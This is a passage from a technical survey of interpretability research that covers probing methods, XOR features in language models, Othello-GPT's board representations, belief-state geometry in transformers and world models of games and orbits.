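The control gave the opposite result when the probe was used to identify the first letter of a word. On one Gemma model, the probe scored 0.912 with real labels and 0.346 with shuffled ones. A simpler method, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, found the correct letter in at most 8.1% of cases. Nadaf infers that the model encodes the letter non-linearly. But the comparison didn't include a trained linear probe, so the letter might be linearly decodable along a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

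The failure on object colours is not good evidence that the models lack this information. The dataset had only 85 objects, 68 of them used for training, and a probe may need many more to find the relevant directions in a vector of about 4,000 numbers.

### How easily a feature can be extracted

Two probes can reach similar accuracy after training even if one needed far more labeled examples. One alternative to accuracy is description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first few labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode and decode the next batch, retraining after each batch. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so labels predicted correctly with high confidence take almost none.

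Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe on one layer predicts them with 99% confidence after 100 examples, while a probe on another layer needs 500. If each probe gives both answers equal probability before that point and is always correct after it, encoding all the labels using the probe's predictions takes about 113 bits for the first layer and 507 for the second. The two probes end with the same accuracy, but the feature is much easier to extract from the first layer.

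V-information modifies the definition of information itself. It fixes a set V of allowed predictors, such as linear probes, and measures how much the activations help the best of them:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Here H_V(z | h) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve when it sees h, and H_V(z) is the lowest without h. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise, unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next. In the XOR network with four equally likely inputs and linear classifiers as V, the raw input carries 0 bits of V-information about XOR and the hidden layer carries 1 bit.

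*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure on a ResNet50 image classifier. The researchers extracted 10,000 features from the activations just before the output layer, about five times as many as there are units. They then measured how well linear probes could predict each feature from earlier layers, and defined its complexity as

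K = 1 − (average V-information over the layers)

A feature that is linearly decodable throughout the network has low complexity, and one that only becomes decodable near the end has high complexity.

Fel and colleagues grouped 10,000 features, too many to inspect individually, into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simple features included sky, grass, straight lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity included signs of low image quality and many features related to people, even though the training labels have no class for people. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

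Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Simple features tended to reach the final layers through residual connections, which carry activations past intermediate computations. Complex features generally had less influence on the classifier's decisions. As training continued, the features that mattered most could be decoded from earlier layers.

These scores rest on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as linearly decodable as it can. If a layer stores a feature in a form that only later layers make linearly decodable, the score overestimates the feature's complexity. The study also covers only one network. It obtained its features by decomposing the final activations into directions, so it would probably miss or break up features stored in other ways.

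### Features that a linear probe misses

A short calculation shows why a linear readout does so badly in Shi and colleagues' example of two sparse features stored in opposite directions of one dimension, where the layer contains only

h = f₁ − f₂

The features are independent, and each is on with probability p. Each has variance v = p(1 − p), so h has variance 2v, and the covariance of f₁ with h is v. The best linear prediction of f₁ therefore has

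R² = v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2

where R² is the share of the variance in f₁ that the prediction explains.

With p = 0.01, the best linear prediction of f₁ is 0.01 + h/2. It gives 0.51 when only f₁ is on, 0.01 when neither feature is on, and −0.49 when only f₂ is on. A linear prediction has to shift by equal and opposite amounts for h = 1 and h = −1, although f₁ is 0 at h = −1, just as it is at h = 0. A ReLU avoids the problem by setting negative values of h to 0.

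The choice of score matters here too. If the probe only has to classify f₁ as on or off, the rule "h is greater than ½" fails only when both features are on, which is one input in 10,000. The cut-off is itself a non-linear step, and it is enough for f₁ but not for the XOR of f₁ and f₂. XOR is 1 at both h = 1 and h = −1 but 0 at h = 0, so no single cut-off separates the two cases, even though XOR is just the absolute value of h.

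Shi and colleagues report that a layer's width must grow nearly in proportion to k² for a single linear map to read back every combination of up to k active features. Methods that search for a small set of active features to explain the activation need a width roughly proportional to k. With 100 active features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these widths are about 10,000 and 100 dimensions. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only that a weighted sum cannot recover the feature accurately from that layer.

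### XORs of arbitrary features

Linear probes also sometimes succeed on features that the network has no obvious reason to compute. If a layer stores two yes-or-no features along separate directions, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so AND and OR are automatically linearly decodable. XOR is linearly decodable only if the network adds another direction through a non-linear computation.

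Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in late 2023 that language models often do this even when the result has no obvious use. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this very unlikely, ran experiments to refute it, and published the results in 2024. Marks took true and false statements about which country a city is in, some containing the word "not", and put the name Alice or Bob in front of each. He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, recorded the layer 14 residual stream at the full stop, and trained linear probes on it.

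One of Marks's probes had to classify the XOR of two features: whether the name was Alice and whether the statement contained "not". It was nearly perfect, whereas a probe that detected only whether at least one of them was true would have scored 75%. He got similar results with other pairs, including text that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A language model has no obvious need to know whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present.

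Marks then repeated the experiment after shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. This destroyed what the model had learned but kept the overall statistics of its weights. The name and the word "not" were still linearly decodable, as expected, because each word still had a consistent vector, but the XOR probe no longer beat the 75% baseline. Random non-linear processing of the input was therefore not enough for the probe to beat the baseline in this architecture, and training had contributed something.

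The original dataset had only 2,400 training statements, and the activations had 5,120 dimensions, so a linear probe could have fitted any labels on the training set. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50% on the test set. Marks attributed this to splitting a small balanced dataset, which creates opposite correlations in the two parts. For example, if statements about India are mostly true in the training part, they must be mostly false in the test part. In a repeat with 10,000 inputs, no probe scored far below chance.

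Other attempts were less successful. One researcher, using a different model and product reviews, trained probes that reached over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, and described the result as preliminary. Another found that probes on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, beat the baseline only in the last layer.

The effect cannot extend to all XORs of a large number of features. Twenty features have more than a million XOR combinations. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that at least 2^(n/2) dimensions are needed to make all the XORs of n independent yes-or-no features linearly decodable. This is possible for at most 24 features with 5,120 dimensions.

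### Incidental and useful XORs

Shah distinguished "basic" features, which a model represents strongly, from "derived" ones, such as an XOR that it represents only weakly. In a broader sense, any feature that a network computes from its input is derived, including the truth of a statement, but for Shah truth could be basic if the model uses it enough. Marks's data partly fit this distinction. The name and the word "not" lay along two of the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

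There are two kinds of explanation for the weaker features. On the incidental view, XORs are a by-product of other computations. Suppose a model has separate features for the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, and also computes their AND in order to recognise the person. XOR then needs no further computation, because

XOR = a + b − 2 × AND

Even if the model has no feature for the AND of two unrelated properties, *a* and *b*, it may have many features that correlate slightly with the AND, and a probe could add them up. A probe could also use interference, a slight but systematic difference in how the model represents *a* when *b* is also present. Marks favoured the first explanation, though he was surprised that weak correlations would add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

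The utility view is that the model represents XORs because they are useful. An obvious case is the XOR of another feature with "not", since negating a statement reverses its truth value. Early layers might also compute many combinations because later layers could need any of them. Usefulness is a less convincing explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana", and Shah expected both the utility and incidental explanations to be partly right. Both suggest that XORs of many features should be rare, because each added feature would weaken the incidental effects and make the combination less useful. A model with 20 features might then represent most of the 190 pairs but few of the million larger combinations.

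### Whether such probes generalize

The XOR results initially seemed to imply that linear probes should fail whenever the test data differ from the training data. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for a on examples where b is always 0. On these examples a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe gives them equal weight if the layer represents both equally strongly. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, and the two contributions cancel.

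The table shows the probe's score for each combination, first with equal strengths and then with activations that vary twice as much along the direction for a. The probe's weights are proportional to these strengths, and its cut-off lies halfway between the two training scores.

| a | b | Used in training? | Score, equal strengths (cut-off 1) | Score, a twice as strong (cut-off 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
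| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 4 |

If a and the XOR are equally strong, the probe can't tell the two new cases apart. If a is twice as strong as the XOR, the probe classifies both correctly, although with a smaller margin than in training. Shah therefore replied to the worry about XORs that they do little harm if basic features are strong enough. In Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on statements with Alice's name worked well on statements with Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements that contained it. The XOR of truth and negation may be strong because the model uses it.

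A toy model suggests why XORs might be decodable yet have little effect on most probes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs using 1,000 hidden ReLU units. Each unit learned to give each input one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. Let A be the output of a unit with positive weights on both inputs, B₁ and B₂ the outputs of units with a positive weight on only the first or only the second, and C the output of a unit with negative weights on both. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs,

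first input = 4A + (8/3)B₁ − 4B₂ − (8/3)C

XOR = (20/3)B₁ + (20/3)B₂ − (40/3)C

The network was trained only to compute ANDs, but the same four groups make every yes-or-no function of the two inputs linearly decodable. The readout for XOR needs larger weights, up to 40/3 instead of 4. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when either readout would work, it tends to produce the one for the single input. Newgas notes that this tendency can reverse for some mixtures of weights under one common type of penalty.

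This agrees with Shah's argument, since a probe needs larger weights to read a feature along which the activations vary less. But Newgas inferred the effect on generalization from the weight sizes and did not test it by training probes on restricted data. The toy model also gave similar readouts when its first layer kept random weights, whereas shuffling LLaMA's weights made the XOR disappear. Redundancy may explain the difference, because in another small experiment with random ReLU networks, XORs were linearly decodable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

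Further probing is unlikely to settle whether a language model uses these XORs. Removing the XOR direction from the model's activations could help, because this should change its predictions more if the model uses the XORs than if they are incidental.

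## Board positions and game states inside sequence models

The rules of a board game determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare that position with a network's activations. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied example, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. Its activations at first appeared to store the board non-linearly, but researchers using different labels later found that they store it linearly.

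### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its input is a list of squares such as D3 and C5, and each of the 60 squares that players can choose has its own token. Nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours, or that discs flip. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Afterwards its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. A version trained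 without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

The legal moves in Othello depend on the board position. Whether a square is occupied is a linear feature of the move list, because it can be computed by adding up the inputs that stand for that square. The colour of a disc is a non-linear feature, because a move flips the disc only if certain other squares hold certain colours, and those colours depend on earlier flips.

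### The 2022 probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on activations from the trained network's seventh layer. On the untrained network their error never fell below 25.4%, so the probes were probably not computing the board from the moves themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

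They also edited the network's representation of the board. To turn a white disc black, for example, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board. They did this at the latest move, in every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves legal on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially convincing because those boards could not have appeared in any training game.

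Editing a single layer had a weaker effect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others already use it. It may therefore be possible to read the board from one layer but not to control it by editing that layer alone.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that seemed to change its meaning with every move. On odd-numbered moves it responded to white on D1 and black on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the opposite colours. Black usually plays the odd moves, so in both cases E2 held a disc of the player about to move and D1 held an opponent's disc. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so representing absolute colours would help little.

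In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a new network of the same size and got almost identical figures. The table compares their linear probes with the non-linear probes from 2022.

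| Layer | Black/white/empty, linear | Black/white/empty, non-linear (Li and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The linear probe failed on the old labels because "black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white to move":

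| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Mine | White to move | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black | Opponent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White | Opponent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The direction that indicates a black disc when black is to move indicates a white disc when white is to move, so a linear probe trained on both kinds of position can't find a consistent direction for colour. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. If it identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe extracted "mine" and "white to move" and computed their XOR to get the colour.

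Both sets of labels describe non-linear functions of the moves and differ only in how the network stores them. Othello-GPT contains all the information needed for "black" but does not make this XOR linearly decodable. Finding XORs with linear probes in LLaMA-2-13B therefore does not show that networks make every XOR linearly decodable.

According to Nanda, before the new labels were introduced, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both the 2022 and 2023 studies, had thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda and colleagues add that the choice of label can be a matter of taste. If a neuron's activation were the square of the distance between two objects, it would represent distance non-linearly, but it would linearly represent squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

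The new directions also made editing much simpler. Adding one fixed vector per layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with gradient descent. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent.

OthelloGPT seems to have no second linear copy of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the two directions that a linear probe used for each square and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes. They did not test for a non-linear copy.

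### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT combines information about all the moves in parallel. A person would replay the game move by move, but the network can't do that with one layer per move because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves.

The Othello model first identifies the empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it, when the layer's non-linear units had not yet acted. Many heads attend only to every second move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's. This gives a first estimate of whether each disc is "mine" or "yours".

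Later units must account for the flips. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, identified in earlier work, that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But it doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so other units have to correct it when it is wrong. A linear probe can also read from the network which discs the last move flipped.

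The model then computes the legal moves, mostly in layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0). The neuron that led Nanda to the new labels is active when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. These squares lie on a diagonal, so C0 is then a legal move.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

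To test the rules, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that would make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They then switched off the neurons whose decision trees matched one of the patterns. On the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of positions where the other pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions something else in the network also supported the move.

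A linear probe can sometimes decode a board that the network does not use. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, but editing this internal board had no effect on the network's moves. This makes sense because only a linear output layer follows, and a weighted sum cannot check for a combination such as "C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine". In the eight-layer network, editing a single layer worked in the middle layers but failed in the last two, where probes were most accurate.

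### One general rule or many local ones

Othello-GPT may have learned a general model of the game. It may instead have learned many local rules, each only approximately correct and based on a few squares, that together give the correct board state most of the time.

The neurons and the network's errors are both evidence for the second reading. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board became correct. The network may be using shortcuts that work when few squares are empty. It still uses the board late in the game, though, because editing the board changed its late moves as expected. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

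The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 112,000 championship games between human players, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and co-authors showing that this network can predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games treated identical boards alike, probably because those games cover far more of the possible positions.

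The best evidence for a general structure comes from *MetaOthello*, in which Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a pair of games with different rules. In one variant, for example, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing a network's representation of the board in one game worked almost as well with directions from a probe trained on the other game as with directions from a probe trained on the same game.

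In another pair of games, the rules were the same but one game used scrambled names for the squares. The two games' probe directions were unrelated at first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. The best rotation raised this to 0.98, though random directions also reached 0.68 because a rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible. Chawla and colleagues found more convincing evidence by estimating a single rotation for all layers and applying it partway through the computation for a normal game. The network then predicted the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly, at every layer except the last.

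Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure within one board. A standard probe has 192 separate directions, one for each square and state. Theirs learns one vector per square and one per state and combines them:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s stands for square s, f_c for state c, and B is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Most of this saving is less significant than it looks, because choosing among three states requires only two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in all. The geometry of the learned square vectors is more informative. They lie on a curved surface that preserves the order of rows and columns, although neither is given in the input.

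These findings are compatible if the network has one common format for the board and many local rules that write to it and read from it. The experiments on shared structure would then be evidence about the format, while the decision trees describe the rules. A transformer has no built-in way to apply one neuron's rule at every square, so even a general rule would need many copies. This combined account fits the evidence best, but it is incomplete. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no decision tree that describes them well, and Singh and colleagues note that other work has found disc-flipping circuits that their method cannot describe.

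*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, developed a representation of the board layout, so this representation is not limited to one small network.

### Rubik's cubes

Predicting moves does not always produce such an accurate hidden state. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve 2 × 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 × 3 Rubik's cubes. The input lists the colours of the scrambled cube, followed by the moves of a shortest solution, but does not show the cube after any of those moves.

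Linear probes were trained to predict the colour of every square after each move. In networks trained only to predict moves, the probes' average accuracy was 39% on the small cube and 56% on the large one, compared with 17% for guessing among six colours. The higher accuracy on the large cube does not necessarily mean that its network tracks the colours better. A turn moves only 20 of the 54 squares on the large cube, compared with 12 of the 24 on the small one, so a larger share of the starting colours remains correct. The network for the large cube was also bigger.

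Tracking the state may have been less useful to these networks than to Othello-GPT. Every turn of a cube is legal, and a network that has found a solution from the starting colours could continue it without computing each intermediate cube. When Gupta and colleagues pretrained the small-cube network to predict the cube's state after random moves, accuracy rose to 75%, even with only an eighth of the data available for this stage. Editing the network's representation of the cube also changed its predicted move more reliably.

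Networks with more accurate cube representations gained more from later reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving cubes. Across 41 networks per cube size, the correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the networks with the least accurate representations raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. The correlation doesn't prove that the representation caused the gains, because the networks differed in how much they had been trained on state prediction, and that training could have helped in other ways.

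### Simulators of Breakout and Pong

In both of these games, the input either never shows the state or shows it only at the start. *What Do World Models Learn in RL* (Zhang, 2026) studied networks that take the screen as input and predict what it will show next. IRIS converts each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that probes explained in Breakout at each network's best layer. A negative value means the probe did worse than always predicting the average.

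| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, non-linear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can already decode the paddle and the score from the pixels, so the near-perfect results for them are not evidence of derived features. Only the ball's position became easier to decode, and the negative values for raw pixels probably exaggerate that difference because the probes were overfitting. Linear probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, whereas a probe that had learned nothing would score about 0. In IRIS, the part that turns images into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer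 added only 0.02.

In Breakout, one late layer of DIAMOND appears to store the ball's position non-linearly, since a linear probe reached an R² of −0.27 and a non-linear probe reached 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer reached 0.95. Zhang attributes the non-linear storage to connections that carry earlier activations past the middle of the network. Given the Othello results, other labels, such as the ball's position relative to the paddle, would be worth trying.

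Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions. Larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. But a large enough shift in almost any direction would change the predictions, and the test did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. Zhang calls the method coarse. The Othello experiments were a stricter test because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal after each edit.

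## Beliefs and physical forces that the input never states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but most data leave something uncertain. A predictor then does best by working out how probable each hidden state is. Physical forces are also missing from the input, although a planet's successive positions determine its acceleration. Probes have found both probabilities and forces in networks trained only to predict what comes next. The evidence for forces is more contested, because one such network predicted orbits almost perfectly but then failed to learn the law of gravity from examples.

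### Updating a belief

In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state emits a token at random at each step and may then change to another state, also at random. An observer who knows the probabilities of each token and each change, but sees only the tokens, can calculate how likely each state is given the tokens so far. The list of these likelihoods, one for each state, is called the belief state.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each persists with probability 0.9 from one step to the next. State A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3. Otherwise they emit "0". The observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees "1" twice. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A changes as follows:

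1. After the first "1", it is (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.
2. The state may now change, which lowers the belief to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.
3. After the second "1", it is (0.682 × 0.8)/(0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3) = 0.851.

The update is non-linear because it divides by the total probability of the token, which itself depends on the current belief. The same calculation for all four pairs of tokens gives these results:

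| First token | Second token | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.851 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.380 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.506 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.099 |

Changing the second token from "0" to "1" raises the belief by 0.471 if the first token was "1", but by only 0.407 if it was "0". If the belief were a weighted sum of the tokens, the two increases would be equal.

With any number of states, the rule for a token x is

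η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

A network that predicts only the next token still has to track more than that token's probabilities. In a sequence that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, an observer who has seen nothing gives 0 and 1 equal odds of coming next. An observer who has just seen "01" knows that a random bit is due and gives the same odds, but only this observer knows that the two tokens after the random bit will be 0 and 1.

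### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers compute belief states. They trained one on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. A belief state's three probabilities, one for each hidden state, add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each token's update maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating these updates produces a fractal, which is the specific pattern the theory predicts.

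They ran every possible input sequence through the trained network and used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The result closely reproduced the fractal. A regression on 64 numbers might produce a desired shape by itself, so they ran several controls. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong input sequences, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20% of the sequences, it worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

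In Mess3, different belief states always give different next-token probabilities, so it cannot show that the network stores more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on repeated groups of two random bits followed by their XOR. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%.

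This regression worked only on the activations of all layers joined together. The last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, as long as earlier layers keep them for later positions. The task doesn't require a linear representation, since a hand-built transformer solves it perfectly without one. The theorem about next-token prediction and hidden concepts concerned the logarithms of such probabilities, whereas this regression recovered the probabilities themselves. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

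### Splitting the world into factors

A joint belief about many hidden quantities could take up far more dimensions than a separate belief about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Each combination of the processes' outputs became one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in a total of 5 × 2 = 10.

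Keeping a separate belief about each factor loses no information if the factors are independent given the tokens. For example, if two yes-or-no factors are "yes" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, those two numbers are enough to calculate the four joint probabilities, which are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The two main directions for each factor were nearly perpendicular to those for the others. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint belief, gave similar results.

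The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which carry no information about any factor. An observer can't tell which tokens are random. Each token is therefore evidence about all five factors or about none, so the beliefs become correlated and keeping them separate makes predictions worse. The transformers still dropped to using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. At high noise levels, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

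Shai and colleagues infer that transformers are biased towards factored representations. A more general bias towards using few dimensions early in training could also explain these counts. Even without noise, the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the five beliefs require.

### Beliefs in more natural text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable to text written by the language model Gemma-2-2B. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring, and at each token it had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring state. Each state had a fixed direction, which Jerpelea added to Gemma's activations at every token written in that state. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on 400,000 of these documents. A linear probe on the new model's activations explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief state. It identified the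 current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

Most of this result doesn't depend on knowing which states follow which. A transformer trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state still reached 41% on the same documents. The difference of 8 percentage points disappeared before the first change of state in each document, where knowing the order of the states doesn't help. The difference is therefore good evidence of belief updating, though it is small.

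Pretrained language models also seem to represent beliefs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave numbers drawn from a normal distribution to Llama-3.2 and found that the model's beliefs about the distribution's parameters lay along curved surfaces.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The input gave the coordinates of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next coordinates with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations used Newton's law of gravitation,

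F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of a planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a smaller dataset with the force as the desired output. Its force predictions were poor. To find the law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. The same procedure found the correct law for a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

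Missing information may explain part of this gap. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so acceleration would have been a fairer target. The missing information would not by itself explain why the formulas omit the distance.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of a solar system's state. To test many functions, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. (A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.) The probe works as follows:

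1. Choose a set of hidden states that the network might have learned, and make a small dataset with invented labels that depend only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat this with many invented datasets.
4. Check whether inputs in the same state consistently get the same prediction, and whether inputs in different states often get different ones.

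For example, suppose R moves a marker one step to the right along a line and L moves it one step back. The sequences R and RRL leave the marker in the same position, so a network that generalises by position should give them the same label in every invented dataset. The orbit network did badly on a version of this test for continuous states. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

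Unlike an activation probe, the inductive bias probe changes the network's weights. It measures whether the network uses a quantity when it learns something new. It gives the same result for any equivalent description of the state, so researchers don't have to choose between labels like "black" and "mine". But the result depends on the fine-tuning procedure.

The two methods can give conflicting results for the same kind of network. Linear probes recover the board from Othello networks almost perfectly, but a transformer pretrained on Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at giving identical boards the same labels (it scored 0.70 and the untrained one 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

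### Two replies from 2026

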